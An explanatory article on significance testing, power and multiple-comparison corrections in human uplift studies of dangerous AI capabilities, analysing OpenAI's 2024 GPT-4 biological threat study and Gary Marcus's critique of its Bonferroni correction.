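# Multiple-comparison corrections and conservative statistical tests in studies of dangerous AI capabilities

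## What a finding of "no significant uplift" means

A human uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with help from an AI model. Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group can use the internet and other ordinary resources, and the treatment group can also use the model. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and the researchers compare the groups' graded results. Because the groups are assigned at random, a difference too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the model caused it.

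*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the improvement in performance a determined user gains from having a model in addition to the documents, search engines and software already available. A model that only repeats what a web search would have found provides no uplift. The term "uplift" presumes an improvement, and *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls it a misnomer because some studies find that access to AI does not raise performance.

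*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had access to language models, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The paper reports no significant difference.

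Developers and governments increasingly use findings of "no significant uplift" when deciding whether a model is safe to release, so the definition of "significant" can affect those decisions. The statistical conventions behind the term came into dispute after OpenAI published a study of GPT-4 and biological threats in January 2024.

### The terms of a significance test

The analysis usually starts from a null hypothesis, here the assumption that the model gives no uplift. Even if that assumption is true, the two groups' average scores will almost never match exactly, because some volunteers are more skilled than others and random assignment does not divide them evenly. The p-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. A p-value of 0.03 means that if the model gave no uplift, about 3 in 100 such studies would still show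 a gap this large or larger.

A p-value of 0.03 is calculated by assuming that the model gives no uplift, so it cannot also be the probability that this assumption is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, put first in their list of 25 misreadings the idea that such a result means there is a 3% chance of no uplift. The calculation also assumes, for instance, that nobody chose which analysis to present by looking at its p-value.

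Researchers call a result significant if its p-value is at or below a threshold called alpha, conventionally 0.05. The test can err in two ways. A false alarm is a finding of uplift when there is none, and alpha is the rate of false alarms that researchers tolerate in that case. A miss is a failure to detect uplift that exists. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size, and it equals one minus the miss rate.

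Any study is more likely to detect a large effect than a small one. To compare effects across different scoring scales, researchers use the standardised effect size, which is the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, an uplift of 1 point is an effect of 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average person in the treatment group would score higher than about 69% of the control group.

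Researchers choose alpha before they see any data, and the false-alarm rate then stays at that level in a study of 20 people or 2,000, provided the other assumptions hold. They can't set the miss rate as directly, because it depends on alpha, the number of participants and the size of the true effect, which the study is meant to find out. A small study therefore keeps its 5% false-alarm rate but is more likely to miss a real effect. "Not significant" is the default result, and it stands unless the data are strong enough to overturn it.

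*Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing* argues that a real compromise between false positives and false negatives would require researchers to work out the power of their test and consider how serious each error would be in the case at hand. It therefore rejects the claim, sometimes made, that the 0.05 threshold is a sensible compromise.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical study, each group has 25 people and the model's true effect is 0.5 standard deviations. The researchers use a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement, with alpha at 0.05. A normal approximation, which treats the difference between the group averages as following a bell curve, gives the power in four steps.

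1. Measure scores in standard deviations. The difference between two averages of 25 people each then has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √(2/25), or 0.283.
2. Divide the true effect by that standard error. The answer is 0.5 ÷ 0.283, which is the same as 0.5 × √(25/2), or 1.77. On average, then, the study's result will lie 1.77 standard errors above zero.
3. Find the bar for significance. A bell curve centred on zero has 5% of its area beyond 1.645, so the test counts a result as significant if it lies at least 1.645 standard errors above zero.
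4. Subtract: 1.77 − 1.645 is about 0.12. Results scatter around 1.77 with a standard deviation of 1, so the chance of clearing the bar is the area of the bell curve below 0.12, which is about 55%.

The study has 55% power. If the model helps people by half a standard deviation, 45 out of 100 such studies will report no significant uplift, a miss rate nine times the false-alarm rate. The 55% is an approximation. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends an exact calculation for groups smaller than about 30, which lowers the power here by only about one percentage point.

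The same calculation can be reversed to find how many people a study needs. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard formula. In its one-sided form, the number per group is 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.5², where 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, a conventional target. The result is 49.5, so the researchers need about 50 people per group, twice as many as they have. Because the effect size is squared, halving it to 0.25 would quadruple the required sample to almost 200 people per group.

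Power of a one-sided test at 0.05, by the same approximation:

| People per group | True effect 0.2 | True effect 0.5 | True effect 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 30% | 56% |
| 25 | 17% | 55% | 88% |
| 50 | 26% | 80% | 99% |
| 100 | 41% | 97% | over 99% |

Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners about 16 uplift studies, whose samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A study that splits 110 people into two equal groups has about 84% power to detect an effect size of 0.5 but only 28% to detect one of 0.2. Whether a typical study is big enough therefore depends on the smallest uplift that would be worrying, which statistics cannot determine. Vaccaro and colleagues judge the existing studies harshly and list inadequate samples among the studies' main faults.

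A trial can have less power than planned if its designers misjudge the success rates. Hong and colleagues designed their trial for 90% power, assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish the core sequence, but hardly anyone in either group did. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and they describe it as underpowered.

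*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot with volunteers, concludes that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies and that a rich description of how people use the model should come first. Such a description may well be more informative than the result of a significance test with 17% power, but it has no known error rate, and someone deciding whether to release a model may want one.

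### Why "not significant" is not "no effect"

Suppose the study with 25 people per group observes a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. That is 1.41 standard errors above zero, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.08, so the researchers report no significant uplift. Their best estimate of the uplift is still 0.4, and a true effect of 0.8 would fit the data as well as a true effect of zero, since both are 0.4 away from the observed difference. The 90% confidence interval, which is the range of effects that one-sided tests at 0.05 in either direction would not reject, runs from −0.07 to 0.87 and so includes both zero and a very large uplift.

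In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) gave an example of the harm that can come from treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after a heart attack had reached significance, but together the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognize the treatment's value because most of the individual trials looked like failures.

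The misreading is still very common. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect, while only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. Their estimate is higher than earlier ones partly because they also counted softer wording, such as a statement that two groups were "similar".

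*Statistical significance and its critics*, which defends significance testing, agrees with the method's opponents that a non-significant result is not evidence for the null hypothesis. It adds that when Jerzy Neyman, one of the method's founders, wrote of "accepting" a hypothesis, he meant only that the test had not rejected it.

Showing that a model gives no meaningful uplift takes a different test, known as equivalence testing. Researchers first choose the smallest uplift that would matter, then test whether the data rule out an uplift that large. Halsey (2025) explains the approach in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend it for uplift studies that find nothing significant. Only the upper limit matters for a claim about safety. If the smallest uplift of concern is 0.5 standard deviations, a study with 25 people per group can rule it out at the 5% level only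 if the observed difference is below about 0.035. If the model gives no uplift, the study would succeed 55% of the time, so it is as poor at ruling out an uplift of 0.5 as it is at detecting one.

### Bias toward null findings

Significance tests usually guard more strictly against false positives than against false negatives, which suits drug trials. Altman and Bland think it is usually reasonable to refuse a new treatment until there is evidence in its favour. They doubt that this default is good enough when public health is at stake and the lack of a finding becomes a reason to do nothing. An uplift study is closer to the second case, because the effect it tests for is the danger, and the default conclusion of no significant uplift is reassuring.

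False alarms still do harm. Paskov and colleagues warn that weak studies can create false confidence, but also that they can trigger needlessly burdensome obligations. This second risk makes it appealing to limit false alarms more strictly than a single one-sided test at 0.05 does.

Every extra test is another chance of a false positive, so researchers correct for running many tests. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides alpha by the number of tests. The choice of test also matters. A two-sided test splits alpha between improvement and deterioration, and an exact test computes its p-value from the full probability distribution of possible tables instead of an approximation that may fail in small samples. Researchers can also adopt a stricter significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026)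 recommends 0.005 for novel claims about the effects of AI, because early false positives in a young field set bad precedents.

All of these can raise the threshold for significance, which is 1.645 in the worked example. With the same participants and the same true effect, a higher threshold lowers power below 55%. A "bias toward null findings" in this sense means a lower chance of detecting real uplift, not a distorted estimate of its size. If researchers repeated the example study many times, the observed differences would average 0.5 whatever threshold they used, and a stricter threshold would only make fewer of them significant. The estimates become misleading when readers look only at the significant results. In the example, a difference has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, and those that reach it average about 0.7, well above the true effect.

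## Corrections for testing many things at once

The worked example used a single test, but real uplift studies usually run several because they grade people on more than one task or analyse novices and experts separately. OpenAI's 2024 study, for example, compared accuracy on five tasks in two populations, which makes ten comparisons on accuracy alone.

Suppose a model gives no uplift on anything, and the researchers run every test with alpha at 0.05. Each test then has a 95% chance of avoiding a false alarm. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one carries no information about the others, the chance that all m tests avoid a false alarm is 0.95^m. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^m, or 23% for 5 tests, 72% for 25 and 92% for 50.

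The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a family of tests, which is the set of tests over which an analyst chooses to control false alarms. Choosing the family takes judgement as well as mathematics. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, distinguishes weak control, which limits this error rate only if every null hypothesis is true, from strong control, which limits it however many effects are real. Uplift studies need strong control because a model may well help with some tasks and not others.

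### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest way to get strong control is to divide alpha by the number of tests. With an alpha of 0.05 and five tests, each test has to reach 0.01. The correction is named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, although *Etymologia* (2015) credits its first use to the statistician Olive Jean Dunn.

The proof uses only the union bound, also called Boole's inequality: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The sum can be too high because it counts twice any occasion when two of the events happen together.

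1. Suppose there are m tests, and the null hypothesis is true for m₀ of them. Only those m₀ tests can produce a false alarm.
2. At the corrected threshold, each of them has at most an α/m chance of doing so.
3. By the union bound, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most m₀ × α/m.
4. Since m₀ cannot exceed m, this is at most α.

With five tests and no real effects, the bound is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. If the model really helps with three of the five tasks, only two false alarms are possible and the bound falls to 0.02.

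### Correlated tests

None of those steps requires the tests to be independent, though many people believe the correction does. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wrote in an essay about OpenAI's study that a Bonferroni correction makes sense when there are "many uncorrelated tests" and no clear prior hypothesis. Correlation between tests does not remove the need to correct. Whether a prior hypothesis does is a separate question.

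The mistake also appears in the scientific literature. *Statistical inference in ensemble modeling of cellular metabolism* describes the correction as valid only for independent variables, and *The MTHFR C677T polymorphism and protection against Legg-Calvé-Perthes disease in children* lists independence among the correction's assumptions. Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022) explicitly reject this "popular belief" in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*.

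The confusion probably comes from the formula 1 − 0.95^m, which does require independence. The Šidák correction, a close relative of Bonferroni, also requires it, because it solves that formula for the threshold that gives exactly 5%. For five tests, that threshold is 0.0102 instead of Bonferroni's 0.01. Hemerik warns that the Šidák threshold can let through too many false alarms if the tests are negatively correlated. Bonferroni is slightly stricter but holds under any dependence between the tests.

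Correlation changes how strict the correction is. In an uplift study, the same volunteers often attempt every task, so if chance puts more of the skilled people in the treatment group, that group will tend to score higher on everything, and false alarms will tend to occur together. The table below shows the chance of at least one false alarm in five one-sided tests when the model gives no uplift. It assumes that the test results follow bell curves and that every pair has the same correlation.

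| Correlation between tests | No correction (each at 0.05) | Bonferroni (each at 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 4.0% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 5% | 1.0% |

In the last row, the five tests are really one test repeated five times, so a p-value of 0.05 would have been enough. The correction requires 0.01, which is five times stricter than necessary but still keeps the error rate below 5%. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* points out that the uncorrected error rate can lie anywhere between α and mα, and both extremes involve strong dependence. Bonferroni uses its whole 5% only at the upper extreme, where two false alarms never happen together, so it is stricter than necessary even when the tests are independent.

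*The conservative Bonferroni correction* (2016) observes that with many tests the correction is close to exact unless the correlation between them is very high. It suggests that people confuse correlation between true effects with correlation between chance errors. A model that helps with one laboratory task may well help with the next, so the true effects can be strongly correlated, but how conservative the correction is depends on whether the chance errors coincide.

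Skipping the correction is unsafe even when tests are correlated. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* simulated 48 ways of analysing the same medical question when there was no real association. Without correction, at least one of the 48 analyses gave a false positive in 70% to 76% of the simulated datasets, compared with about 91% expected for independent tests.

### What the correction costs

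In the worked example, the study's result is on average 1.77 standard errors above zero, and a single test at 0.05 has 55% power. With five tests, the threshold for significance rises from 1.645 to 2.326 standard errors. The average result is then 0.56 standard errors below the threshold (1.77 − 2.33 = −0.56), so power falls to about 29%, the area of the bell curve below −0.56. The rest of the table is calculated the same way, and the last column uses the sample-size formula from the previous section.

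| Tests | Corrected alpha | Bar (standard errors) | Power per test | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.645 | 55% | 50 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.326 | 29% | 81 |
| 25 | 0.002 | 2.878 | 13% | 111 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 3.090 | 9% | 124 |

With 50 tests, 91 out of 100 such studies would fail to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation in performance on a given task due to the model.

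The required sample grows much more slowly than the number of tests. Fifty tests need about two and a half times as many people as one test, and going from one test to five accounts for more than 40% of that increase. The correction is therefore manageable for researchers who plan for it. Power falls most when they recruit only enough people for one test and then divide alpha by 50. A study with 110 people in two equal groups, the median size that Paskov and colleagues found, has 84% power to detect an effect of 0.5 with one test, but 62% with five tests and 32% with 50.

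A method that accounted for correlation could recover some of this lost power. If the five tests in the worked example had correlations of 0.5, each could use a threshold of about 0.013 instead of 0.01, which would raise its power from 29% to 32%. At a correlation of 0.9, the power would be about 42%. Bonferroni therefore does lose power unnecessarily when tests are correlated, but most of the loss in the table comes from controlling the family-wise error rate at all.

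### One named effect or any effect

These figures apply to a single test chosen in advance, such as uplift on the step of formulating a pathogen. The chance of detecting at least one effect can be much higher. Suppose the model raises performance by half a standard deviation on all five tasks and the tests are independent. Each test has a 71% chance of missing the effect, so the chance that all five miss is 0.71⁵, or about 18%. The study therefore has an 82% chance of detecting uplift on at least one task, compared with 55% for the original single test. With 25 independent tests of real effects, the chance would be 97%, even though each test has only 13% power.

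The 82% chance of detecting at least one effect is a best case. If the tests have correlations of 0.5, it falls to about 62%, because an unlucky draw of volunteers hurts every test at once. If only one of the five effects is real, the chance of detecting it is 29%. If all five are real and the tests are independent, the chance of detecting all of them is 0.2%.

Hemerik usually defines the power of a multiple testing method as the expected share of real effects that it detects, and notes that a less common definition is the chance of detecting at least one. For a claim about safety, the better definition depends on how the danger arises. If a model helps a little with everything, a study with many corrected tests has a good chance of detecting an effect. If the danger lies in one difficult step on which people would otherwise fail, the power of the test for that step matters, and each additional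 test reduces that power.

### Less costly methods

Several correction methods are less strict than Bonferroni, so more effects count as significant. Suppose a study tests five tasks, A to E, and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.024 and 0.30. Without correction, A, B, C and D are significant at 0.05, but with Bonferroni only A is.

**Holm.** The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and makes the threshold more lenient after each success.

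1. Compare the smallest, 0.004, with 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01. It passes, so A is significant.
2. Compare the next, 0.012, with 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125. It passes, so B is significant.
3. Compare 0.020 with 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.0167. It fails, so the analyst stops, and C, D and E are not significant.

The relaxed thresholds don't raise the family-wise error rate. If A is a real effect, at most four true null hypotheses remain, so dividing by four is enough. If A is a false alarm, the family already contains an error, and further false alarms don't add to the family-wise error rate. Like Bonferroni, Holm's method works under any dependence, and it never declares fewer effects significant than Bonferroni does, so there is little reason to choose Bonferroni if the only goal is to limit the family-wise error rate. But if nothing passes Bonferroni, nothing passes Holm either, because Holm's first step is the same.

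**Hochberg.** This method uses Holm's thresholds but starts from the largest p-value.

1. Compare 0.30 with 0.05. It fails.
2. Compare 0.024 with 0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.025. It passes, so D is significant, and so is every task with a smaller p-value.

Hochberg's method declares A, B, C and D significant, although C failed its own comparison under Holm. If all five p-values had been 0.04, Hochberg would have declared all five significant, while Bonferroni and Holm would have declared none. However, Hochberg's method does not guarantee control of the family-wise error rate under every kind of dependence between the tests. *Some key multiplicity questions* (2011), a presentation on the main outcomes of studies, generally advises against it for that reason.

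The **Benjamini–Hochberg** method instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. The share counts as zero if no results are declared significant. The threshold for the i-th smallest p-value is 0.05 × i/5, and the analyst again starts from the largest.

1. Compare 0.30 with 0.05. It fails.
2. Compare 0.024 with 0.04. It passes, so A, B, C and D are significant.

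Hochberg's method gave the same result, but only because D's p-value was just below 0.025. At 0.035, only A and B would have been significant under Hochberg's method, while all four would still have been significant under Benjamini–Hochberg.

The thresholds are easier to compare side by side:

| Task | P-value | Bonferroni | Holm and Hochberg | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
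| B | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.024 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Significant | | A | Holm: A, B; Hochberg: A–D | A–D |

The two aims differ more in practice as the number of tests grows. *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing and False-Discovery Rates*, a textbook chapter, applies methods for both to a study of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. With a limit of 0.1, Holm's method picks out 7 genes and Benjamini–Hochberg picks out 28. A geneticist looking for candidates to study further can accept that a few of the 28 will be false. However, Benjamini–Hochberg gives a weaker guarantee, and the theorem Hemerik presents for it assumes independence or a particular form of positive dependence.

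The same chapter raises the question of whether one gene's significance should depend on the results for other genes. The same question applies to task D. If A, B and C had all had p-values of 0.5, D's 0.024 would have been the smallest. Its threshold would have been 0.01, and it would not have been significant under any of these methods. Someone who cares only about task D may find that hard to accept.

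**Westfall–Young.** Westfall and Young's method uses the raw data to estimate how the tests are correlated, whereas the four methods above use only the p-values.

1. Shuffle the labels "model" and "no model" among the volunteers, keeping each person's five scores together. This breaks any link between the model and the scores but preserves the correlations between tasks.
2. Recompute all five p-values and record the smallest.
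3. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of shuffles in which the smallest p-value is 0.004 or less is the adjusted p-value for A.
4. If that share is at most 0.05, declare A significant, remove task A and repeat the procedure for B with the remaining four tasks. Continue until a task fails.

The result therefore depends on the correlations between the tests as well as on the five p-values. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7 and the test statistics are normally distributed, the adjusted p-value for C is about 0.044, compared with 3 × 0.020 = 0.06 under Holm. C passes, and then D does, so A, B, C and D are all significant. If the correlations were 0.5, C's adjusted p-value would be 0.051, and the analyst would stop after B, as with Holm.

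Hemerik compared the methods on data from 71 bacterial samples, testing 4,088 genes for an association with vitamin production. Holm's method found 53 associations and the Westfall–Young method found 74. In the simulation with 48 analyses of one question, a similar resampling method kept the false-alarm rate at 5%, while Bonferroni was stricter than necessary. Resampling suits uplift trials because random assignment justifies the shuffling, as long as the model changes nobody's score on the tasks where the null hypothesis is true. It requires individual scores, so outside readers usually can't apply it to a published table of averages.

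### The dispute over Bonferroni

In the well-known article *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (1998), the medical epidemiologist Perneger argues that the correction tests the wrong hypothesis. By this account, the study-wide error rate concerns only the "universal null hypothesis" that two groups are identical on every variable. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that the groups differ on at least one variable, but not which one. Perneger calls this "a correct answer to a largely irrelevant question". Perneger also objects that the correction makes analysts more likely to miss real effects. For example, a patient with a high level of a heart enzyme might go untreated because the doctor had ordered other blood tests too.

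The first objection misdescribes Bonferroni. Frane (2019), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that the correction does support conclusions about individual hypotheses, because it controls the family-wise error rate in the strong sense. As the proof above shows, the bound holds whichever null hypotheses are true, so an analyst who finds tasks A and C significant can draw a conclusion about each of them.

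The universal null hypothesis is also more relevant to a safety claim than to most medical research, because a developer who reports no significant uplift on any task is making a statement about all the tasks together. Perneger accepts adjustment when the universal null hypothesis is of real interest, when researchers repeat one test in many subgroups, and when they search for associations without hypotheses set in advance. Even in those cases, Perneger prefers that researchers plainly describe which tests they ran and why.

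In *Some Desirable Properties of the Bonferroni Correction*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2019) defend the correction against its reputation for being too strict. Bonferroni keeps the expected number of false alarms in the whole family at or below alpha, however the tests are correlated, and Hemerik notes that Holm's method does not always do so. Five identical tests, for example, raise false alarms together, so although Bonferroni's 1% chance of any false alarm looks far too strict, the expected number is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, exactly the intended level. Someone who thinks five false alarms are worse than one therefore has a reason to prefer Bonferroni even when the tests are highly correlated.

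Perneger's objection about misses is harder to answer, because the fall from 55% to 29% is simple arithmetic. The chance of finding at least one effect partly offsets this fall, but only when several effects are real. Perneger's own example of a sound use of the correction, factory inspection of light bulbs, depends on the same condition. Inspectors reject a lot if a sample from it contains too many defective bulbs. If they take 20 samples instead of one and reject the lot when any sample fails, they will reject too many good lots, and a stricter limit for each sample restores the intended error rate. The stricter limit lets few additional bad lots through, because all 20 samples come from the same lot and a bad lot has 20 chances to fail. A model that helps with only one of 20 tasks has one chance to be detected, at the stricter threshold.

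## The dispute over OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 and biological threats

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) brought these trade-offs into public dispute. The study compared small groups of people on many measures at once. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", a test that would show with reasonable confidence whether a model makes dangerous biological information easier to get than the internet already does. OpenAI found no significant uplift, but added in a footnote that a simpler analysis would have found some.

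The result is now out of date as evidence about AI models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI has classed a later system, ChatGPT Agent, as having "High" capability in biology. The argument about the statistics has lasted longer because researchers face the same choices in every uplift study.

### How the study worked

OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly split each cohort into two groups of 25, one with access to only the internet and the other with access to GPT-4 as well.

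Students used the standard GPT-4, which refuses some dangerous requests, while experts used a research-only version that answers them directly. By one of OpenAI's counts, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. Students also spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. If experts gained more than students, the reason could be their training or the model they used.

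Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Every participant attempted all five in random order and had five hours to finish. Each task involved a different biological agent and process so that nobody could combine the answers into a working plan.

OpenAI recorded five metrics for each task. Three were scored from 1 to 10: accuracy (whether an answer included all the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out), and innovation (whether it found new approaches). The other two were the time taken and how difficult the participant found the task. An expert with a PhD in virology graded the answers against a rubric without knowing who had used GPT-4, a second expert confirmed the grades, and an AI grader checked them again.

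The study's scoring could hide uplift whatever statistical test is used. A participant who missed a preliminary step got no points for later steps that depended on it. OpenAI reasoned that failing a basic step would prevent success later. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that someone who made one early error and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right. If GPT-4 mainly helped with later steps, the accuracy scores would miss part of that help.

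Participants in the treatment group could also choose whether to use GPT-4, and a small fraction never did. The study therefore measured the effect of having access to the model. If the model helps, that effect is smaller than the effect of using it. OpenAI defended this choice by arguing that real attackers might also neglect a useful tool. It gave GPT-4 no browsing or data analysis tools, and acknowledged that these could have made the model more useful.

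### What OpenAI found

People with GPT-4 scored somewhat higher on accuracy and completeness, and the experts gained more than the students.

| Metric | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (10-point scale) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (10-point scale) | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation | Low scores, no trend | Low scores, no trend |
| Time taken | No reduction found | No reduction found |
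| Self-rated difficulty | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Accuracy rose on almost all tasks in both cohorts. On magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 reached the level of experts without it. OpenAI was more cautious about the gain in completeness. Language models write long answers, and people searching the web don't always write down every detail they find, so part of the gain may reflect longer answers rather than greater knowledge.

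OpenAI compared the two groups' averages with one-sided t-tests for every metric, task and cohort, and then applied a Bonferroni correction. None of the differences was significant. The Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranking of the scores instead of their averages, also found no significant differences. Because the t-tests were one-sided, two-sided testing cannot explain the null result on average scores. A separate analysis used exact tests to compare how many people scored 8 or more, and it also found no significant differences.

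OpenAI said that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that the uplift was too small to be conclusive.

### What footnote C leaves open

Footnote C is attached to the sentence that says the accuracy gains were not significant. There, OpenAI says that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference "would be statistically significant".

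This alternative analysis drops the correction, but it also replaces the main analysis's five task scores with a single total. A total is usually more sensitive than the score on any one task, because some of each person's good and bad luck cancels out across tasks. The footnote therefore doesn't show that GPT-4's effect on any particular task would have been significant without the correction. Walsh overstates the footnote's result by writing that without the correction "the results would have been statistically significant".

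OpenAI's text does not give the p-value for total accuracy, although an appendix table lists effect sizes and p-values for the separate analysis of high scores. The footnote is consistent with a p-value of either 0.04 or 0.002, but 0.04 would be weak evidence of uplift and 0.002 would be fairly strong evidence.

It is also unclear whose accuracy the footnote describes. The footnote refers to "this difference", but the sentence it belongs to reports two, one for students and one for experts. It could mean either group or all 100 people. The smallest difference that would be statistically significant helps narrow this down. With 25 people per group, that is about 0.47 standard deviations in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level.

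- For the students' gain of 0.25 points to be significant, the standard deviation of individual students' average scores would have to be no more than about 0.5 points, which would be remarkably narrow on a 10-point scale.
- For the experts' gain of 0.88 points, it would have to be no more than about 1.9 points, which is easy to believe.
- For everyone together, the gain averages about 0.57 points. With 50 people on each side, the standard deviation would have to be no more than about 1.7 points, which is also believable.

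The footnote probably refers to either the experts or all participants, but this calculation cannot show which. The difference matters because a result for all participants would combine two groups that used different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI published its raw data with the study, so a reader can find out by running the tests.

The size of the correction is also uncertain, because OpenAI does not say how many comparisons it corrected for. It describes tests "across all metrics, for each task, and for each cohort". Five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests, which suggests alpha was 0.05 ÷ 50, or 0.001. But OpenAI may have corrected within a smaller family, such as the ten comparisons on accuracy.

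The inferred alpha makes a large difference to what the study could detect. The smallest effect detectable with 80% power is the sum of the significance threshold, in standard errors, and 0.842, multiplied by the standard error of 0.283 from the worked example. For one test, that is (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.283, or 0.70 standard deviations. For 50 tests, it is (3.090 + 0.842) × 0.283, or 1.11 standard deviations.

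| Comparisons in the family | Tests | Alpha | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One total score in one cohort | 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy on five tasks in one cohort | 5 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy on five tasks in both cohorts | 10 | 0.005 | 0.97 |
| Five metrics on five tasks in both cohorts | 50 | 0.001 | 1.11 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.70 means that the average person with GPT-4 outscores about 76% of the people without it, and an effect of 1.11 raises that to about 87%. So a study with 50 corrected tests would often miss an improvement large enough to move a typical participant well into the top quarter of the control group.

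Small groups account for much of this weakness, since even a single uncorrected test could detect only an effect of 0.70 or larger. To detect the same effect with 50 corrected tests, OpenAI would have needed about 63 people per group, or about 250 in all. It deliberately kept the number of participants low because each one learns something about how to create a biological threat, and it pointed out that other developers running similar studies would expose still more people. Uplift studies cannot always make up for lost power by recruiting more people, so the choice of correction matters more in them than in most research.

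### Gary Marcus's objections

Marcus accepted OpenAI's methods for the sake of argument but criticized its analysis. His essay argues that the results should worry readers more than comfort them, and that a "needless and inappropriate correction" hid an effect that OpenAI should have called significant. He guessed that the mistake was unintentional.

Marcus says the Bonferroni correction guards against researchers who make many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and then report the one that looks interesting. He argues that OpenAI had an obvious question before it began, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and that answering it required only one test, which needs no correction.

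The last step is correct. If OpenAI had named total accuracy in advance as its primary outcome (the one measure on which it would base its main conclusion), it could have tested that outcome at 0.05. There is also some evidence that accuracy was the natural choice. OpenAI listed it first among its metrics, defined a score of 10 as successful completion of the task and put accuracy in its headline finding. Self-rated difficulty is only loosely connected to danger, but if the family contained 50 tests, ten of them were on difficulty, and including them made the threshold for accuracy stricter.

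However, OpenAI did not say that it had chosen a primary outcome. It set out to examine five metrics in two cohorts, so anyone who picks total accuracy after seeing the results is choosing from ten totals, or more if those that combine experts and students are included. If GPT-4 had no effect and the ten totals were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at 0.05 would be about 40%. The true chance is lower, because the same people produce all five totals in a cohort, but it is still well above 5%.

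Correcting for those ten totals would give an alpha of 0.005, so a p-value of 0.002 for total accuracy would be significant but a p-value of 0.04 would not. Marcus may be right about the conclusion even if accuracy was only one of several reasonable choices, but the footnote alone is not enough to tell. He proposed the proper remedy, a new study with more experts and "a single preregistered test with no Bonferroni correction". Preregistration means publishing the planned analysis before collecting data, which would remove the suspicion that the test was chosen to suit the result.

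On each of the five tasks, more experts scored 8 or higher with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compares this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%. He says the result is significant even by that crude measure.

Coin flips are independent, but the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so an uneven draw of volunteers could favour the GPT-4 group on every one. For differences that follow bell curves, the chance that all five favour GPT-4 when it has no effect depends on how strongly they are correlated:

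| Correlation between tasks | Chance that all five favour GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% (1 in 32) |
| 0.1 | 5.3% |
| 0.3 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 17% (1 in 6) |

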